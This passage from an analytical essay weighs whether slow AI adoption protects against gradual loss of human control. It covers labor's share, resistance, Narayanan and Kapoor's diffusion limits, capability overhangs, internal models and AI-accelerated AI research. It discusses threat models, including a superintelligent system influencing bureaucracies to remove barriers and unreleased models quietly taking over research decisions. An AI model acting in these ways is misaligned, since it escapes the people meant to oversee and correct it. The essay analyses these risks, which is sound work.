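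The drop in the past year is harder to dismiss. Labor's share fell by 1.8 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with about 0.15 points a year since 1980. Some of this may come from revisions to the data. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* puts labor's share at 51.0% in the first quarter of 2026, which would mean that 1.4 of the 1.8 points were lost in just two quarters.

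A rough calculation suggests that time saved by AI can explain only a little of it. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of working hours saved by generative AI has been growing by about half a percentage point a year. If firms turned all of that time into extra output and kept the entire gain, labor's share would fall from 51.4% to

51.4 / 1.005 ≈ 51.1%

This accounts for 0.3 of the 1.8 points. It leaves out systems that work without an employee and the profits of chipmakers and AI companies, which could lower labor's share without AI replacing anyone. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, credits AI with part of the productivity growth behind the decline in labor's share, while the economist Gregory Daco thinks most of that growth predates AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics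 (2026), reports that layoffs due to AI remain uncommon and that firms mostly respond by retraining staff.

The decline weakens the evidence for the argument more than the argument itself. The share's fall of 11 points in a quarter of a century makes a much larger fall easier to imagine. But higher rents or different tax returns can also lower the share, even while firms need their workers as much as ever. A good deal of delegation also wouldn't affect the share. For example, the wholesaler's owner could raise the limit for automatic payments tenfold without changing anyone's pay.

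### Resistance, conflict and uneven adoption

The steps about competition and feedback are the most open to criticism, because in them people can do little but adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance as AI displaces skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

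Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. These differences also make Kulveit and colleagues' description of AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum" outdated. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

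Jedlička is right that the scenario contains little open conflict, but he goes too far in claiming that it has no opposing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural opposition to it, and explain why they expect these to be temporary.

Most resistance works because somebody needs the people who resist. AI adoption reduces that need, so people have the most power to resist early on, when they have the least reason to. Screenwriters could stop film production in 2023 because studios couldn't make films without scripts. Once a studio can get acceptable scripts from AI, a strike costs it very little. Similarly, soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd does little to stop a government that has autonomous weapons.

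Uneven adoption may not protect human control either. A country that restricts AI gives up some economic growth, so the countries where people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. Conflict could even speed up delegation to AI, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces without it to be outmatched. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a brief direct impact and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

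This reply is weaker if people organize while employers and governments still need them. Early decisions can last a long time, as Jedlička shows with the British law of 1846 that settled a dispute over railway gauges. A law requiring a person to approve large payments might last too. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The wholesaler could comply by paying one clerk to click "approve" on hundreds of invoices a day, and the experiment with Claude Code's users suggests she would catch little.

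The two sides are closer than they seem, because Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. They still disagree about whether the revolt would come while people had enough power to win it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they expect AI to take decades to spread.

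## Whether slow adoption makes loss of control less likely

Slow adoption protects people only if the danger comes through adoption and people use the extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that slow adoption is reassuring. Some of their critics expect AI to spread faster, and others think a slow pace wouldn't help.

### Speed limits at four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that each stage between a new AI method and its economic effects has its own speed limit, and that a laboratory breakthrough doesn't raise the limits on later stages. The table is adapted from one in *AI as Normal Technology*, which came from a talk Narayanan gave at the World Bank.

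| Stage | What slows it | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Building products | Systems that can do a task often can't do it reliably | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Users have to learn what the product is good for and whether it is safe | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms have to reorganize, and laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

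Adoption is probably slowest where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of systems that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex model from the hospital software company Epic shows why buyers are careful. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was an excellent clue in old records, but a warning that depends on it comes too late to help.

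Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies had to collect data on real roads and could add cars only as they became safer.

Slow adoption is only one of the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for worrying less about loss of control. They agree that having a person approve every decision usually fails, because the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. But firms can also audit a system at intervals, limit what it can access, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when something looks wrong. For example, the plumbing-parts wholesaler could freeze all payments whenever the day's total reaches three times the usual amount. Narayanan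 and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, mostly because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. They also expect organizations to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones.

Their best evidence that the market rewards caution comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded carefully and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for lax safety. Social media is their counterexample. Harm from a news feed is hard to trace to any one company, so neither customers nor regulators punished the companies quickly.

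A gradual loss of control would probably resemble the harm from social media more than a car accident. When a car hits a pedestrian, everyone knows whose car it was, but nobody could identify the invoice at which the wholesaler's owner lost control of her purchasing. Market pressure therefore does the least to prevent this kind of harm.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified since

Critics often point to how quickly companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) replies that making a model available (deployment) is different from people adopting it (diffusion). Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second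 opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The guide also separates two arguments that readers tend to merge. One is that economic effects will be slow because better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The other is that people can control AI even without solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone could believe either argument without the other, so even they don't rest the case for safety mainly on slow adoption.

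They narrowed the claim further in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, they write, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before causing harm. They argue that protection has to come from resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and note that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits. This weakens the argument that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt, since extra years help only if governments use them to prepare.

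In their newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake. They also announce a research organization that will measure, among other things, how close AI is to improving itself.

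### A law and an adoption curve

A simple calculation shows how much the pace could matter for legislation. On a logistic curve with pace k, the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 50% is

(ln(0.5 / 0.5) − ln(0.1 / 0.9)) / k = ln(9) / k

That is 4.4 years at k = 0.5, about the pace measured among US firms, and 1.1 years at k = 2.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2026, about 5.3 years later. Suppose a legislature starts work on a law when 10% of firms use AI, and enforcement takes just as long to begin.

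| Pace (log-odds per year) | Years from 10% to 50% | Firms using AI when the law takes effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (electric motors after 1900) | 14.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 (US firms now) | 4.4 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 96 |
| 2 | 1.1 | Over 99.9 |

The law will arrive before half of firms have adopted AI only if the pace stays below ln(9) / 5.3 ≈ 0.41, and the measured pace is slightly higher. When Narayanan and Kapoor write of decades, they mean something closer to the first row.

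The AI Act may be too pessimistic a guide to how quickly law can respond. ChatGPT didn't exist when the Commission proposed the Act, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. If we count from ChatGPT's release, the delay is 3.7 years, and adoption when the law takes effect would be 41% at k = 0.5 but still over 99% at k = 2. Older laws on liability, medicine or finance also apply to AI from the first day. A late law can still bind firms that already use AI, although they will fight it harder if reversing adoption has become expensive.

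The largest omission is that adopting AI is not the same as delegating decisions to it. Suppose that at the start, 1% of the firms using AI let it make some kind of decision without a person's approval. If that share never changes, only 0.6% of all firms will have delegated such decisions when the law takes effect at k = 0.5. But suppose the share grows at 1.1 per year, the pace at which unreviewed code spread at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output. After 5.3 years it reaches 77% of adopters, or

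0.77 × 0.61 ≈ 47% of all firms

The adoption curve is identical in both cases, so a legislature looking only at the curve couldn't tell whether its law would apply to almost nobody or to half the economy.

### Slow change can go unnoticed

People tend to judge a change by comparing this year with last year. If the wholesaler's owner raised the limit for automatic payments from $5,000 to $50,000 in one week, her accountant would ask why. If she raised it by 25% a year, it would pass $50,000 in the eleventh year, and no single increase would look reckless. Sudden change also gives people something to organize against, such as a wave of layoffs.

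Slow adoption also does not guarantee that institutions will adapt. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, and that people find harmful uses of a technology before institutions work out how to contain them. Two of their examples, engineered junk food and social media, spread over many years, and neither laws nor habits have caught up.

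People can detect slow change by comparing current conditions with a fixed starting point. An auditor who compares the wholesaler's limit with the original $5,000, rather than with last year's figure, will see that it has risen tenfold. Slow change also gives firms time to learn from one another's mistakes.

This answer is convincing about what slow adoption makes possible, but it depends on someone recording the starting point, and almost nobody does that for delegation. Without such records, slow adoption mainly gives people more time to get used to the result.

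### A growing gap between ability and use

Slow adoption would be more reassuring if AI were also improving slowly. When firms change slowly and AI improves fast, a gap opens between what existing systems can do and what organizations use them for, known as a capability overhang.

The Remote Labor Index gives a sense of how fast this gap can grow. It sets AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), in October of that year, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In log-odds, that is a pace of about 3 per year:

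ln(0.413 / 0.587) − ln(0.025 / 0.975) ≈ 3.3 in about 13 months

Over roughly the same period, the share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 25.0%. The best system's success rate and the share of firms using AI measure different things, but together they show that AI can change a lot while adoption moves by a few percentage points.

The gap between what AI can do and how much firms use it could close suddenly if many firms are waiting for AI to meet the same standard. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers would each hand purchasing to AI once it makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 orders. While AI improves from ten mistakes to two, none switches. When it reaches 0.9, they all have a reason to switch in the same year. Real firms have different standards, so the change would be less abrupt, but competition would push hesitant firms to switch. Many would have little to install, because the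 AI would already be in their accounting software.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that language models spread differently from earlier systems because they resemble a human assistant. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a figure of 12% for second opinions on a diagnosis. "Clinical decisions" is a broader category, and the samples may differ too, so the two figures don't establish how far doctors rely on AI. But the ChatGPT study suggests that hospitals' slow purchasing is a weak barrier when staff can open a chatbot themselves.

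Narayanan and Kapoor would argue that benchmarks exaggerate the overhang. A freelance project comes with a written brief and a defined result, while much of what a firm's employees know has never been written down. AI also fell short on almost three projects in five, with a score of 41.3%. The past year supports their view in one respect, since AI's abilities rose enormously but adoption did not jump.

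However, the adoption rate would look the same while an overhang was building up. A better test is how quickly firms hand over tasks that AI has recently learned to do well. If they take years, the organizations are limiting adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If they hand tasks over within months, as Epoch AI began to do with basic chart-making, the limit was the quality of the AI, and more tasks will follow as it improves.

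### Organizations that matter more than the average firm

National adoption rates describe the typical firm, but a loss of control might start elsewhere. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces decisive. In a survey it cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies by summer 2025. The Census Bureau's business survey covers neither civil servants nor soldiers, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

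Among ordinary companies, aggressive adopters could also pressure the rest to adopt AI faster. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that new firms might disregard rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, and outcompete more careful rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor would point to Uber's self-driving unit, where carelessness ended in failure. Uber supports both arguments, because breaking taxi rules harmed mainly competitors and pleased customers, while unsafe cars caused accidents that everyone could see. Delegating purchasing or hiring to AI is probably more like the taxi case, at least until something goes badly wrong.

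Outsiders can see even less of the models that AI companies keep for themselves. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

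If an AI company let an unreleased model make all its research decisions, adoption surveys would not detect the change, because the company would still count as one firm using AI. The change would not appear in payment records either, because the company doesn't buy the model from anyone. Keeping the model internal would also make adoption look slower, since customers would be using older and weaker systems.

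Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model has little power until someone connects it to the outside world, where it would face all the usual barriers to adoption. This is plausible for a model that only answers researchers' questions, but less plausible for one that runs experiments and writes its successor's code, because its errors could end up in products that millions of people use.

The two camps have moved closer together. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, they agree that rapid, secret gains in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centers and technology companies. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to protect people from what happens inside an AI company.

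### If AI speeds up AI research

AI might soon do most of the work of improving AI, which is the most serious challenge to the argument that slow adoption makes loss of control less likely. This feedback loop needs only researchers, computers and models, all of which an AI company already has. Slow adoption by wholesalers and hospitals would make little difference to it.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The forecasters mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the forecaster who expected a superhuman researcher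 soonest gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

Their main reason is a report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29, or 1.9 times as much. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The part due to AI is then roughly

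1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the old pace

At that pace, two years of progress would take about 14 months. In Lifland and colleagues' model, such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with the most aggressive settings.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the total acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% figure is an acknowledged guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. The estimate covers only one company, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October.

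Lifland and colleagues support the forecast with several methods that put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. The group overestimated progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026, which is a reason to doubt any exact date but not to dismiss the trend.

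Kapoor and colleagues raise a good objection to the evidence. They see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked results, where AI is improving rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it isn't. Most of the tests in METR's index have easily checked results. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That experiment used models from before the latest releases, and they plan to repeat it.

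Their deeper objection is that even self-improving AI would face limits that better design can't remove, such as the time needed for clinical trials or for testing products on real customers. AI companies also need revenue to pay for computing power, so slow adoption elsewhere could hold them back a little. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could help overcome these limits, for instance by influencing the bureaucracies that cause some of them. If it could, those bureaucracies would be among the first institutions to lose control, and we couldn't rely on them to slow AI down.

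The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that people will learn within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the joint statement, they add that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if AI that matches top humans at virtually everything is developed and put to use within a decade.

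### Pace and delegation together

*Lab vs. Life* reduces the reassuring case to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when they are tempted to stop. People could choose either way at any pace of adoption, so they could delegate heavily to AI that spreads slowly or stay in charge of AI that spreads fast. The table treats a pace below about 0.4 as slow because a law that takes as long as the AI Act could then arrive before half of firms have adopted AI.

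| Adoption | Delegation | Argument that gains | Argument that weakens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Little | A capability overhang could close suddenly | Ordinary adoption is already eroding control | AI's success on real work, compared with the hours people use it |
| Slow | Deep | Control could slip away unnoticed | Change outruns legislation | Share of decisions that no person approves, weighted by money or people affected |
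| Fast | Little | Widespread access makes later delegation easy | Firms can't do without AI | How often people correct or overrule AI |
| Fast | Deep | Competition forces delegation before laws arrive | Nobody will notice | How many competitors automate the same decision within a year, and what going back would cost |

If adoption is slow and firms delegate little to AI, most of them could stop using it tomorrow and keep operating, which is strong evidence against the ordinary form of gradual disempowerment. This is reassuring only as long as AI does badly at the tasks firms keep for people. If AI could do most of those tasks and firms just hadn't started using it for them, a price cut or a recession might bring years of delayed change all at once.

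Adoption rates are least informative when adoption is slow but delegation is deep. Because so many people work for the largest firms, delegation there could affect most employees while barely changing the firm-weighted rate. Deep delegation could also come about gradually. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting steady progress over a few decades toward systems that can replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, change could be slow enough to fit his forecast and still leave people making few of the important decisions.

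If adoption were fast but delegation limited, nearly every firm would have AI and people would still check its work. How often the wholesaler's clerk overrules the system is a better measure of this checking than how many invoices she approves, provided the firm also plants a few false ones. If she rejects fewer real invoices but still catches the false ones, the system has improved. If she misses the false ones too, the firm has unofficially delegated the decision to the system.

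When firms adopt AI and delegate to it quickly, laws come late, but the change would be hard to miss, and people could resist while employers still needed them. The cost of going back would matter most, because a law could still reverse the change after a bad year if doing so cost firms only a few percent of their profits.

AI-driven AI research could threaten human control in any of the four cases, since it depends on only a handful of companies. To detect it, governments would need to know how fast those companies' unreleased models are improving, how much of the improvement comes from AI, and which research decisions people still make. METR's report is a first attempt to measure the speed of improvement and AI's contribution to it, and it depended on Anthropic's willingness to open its records.
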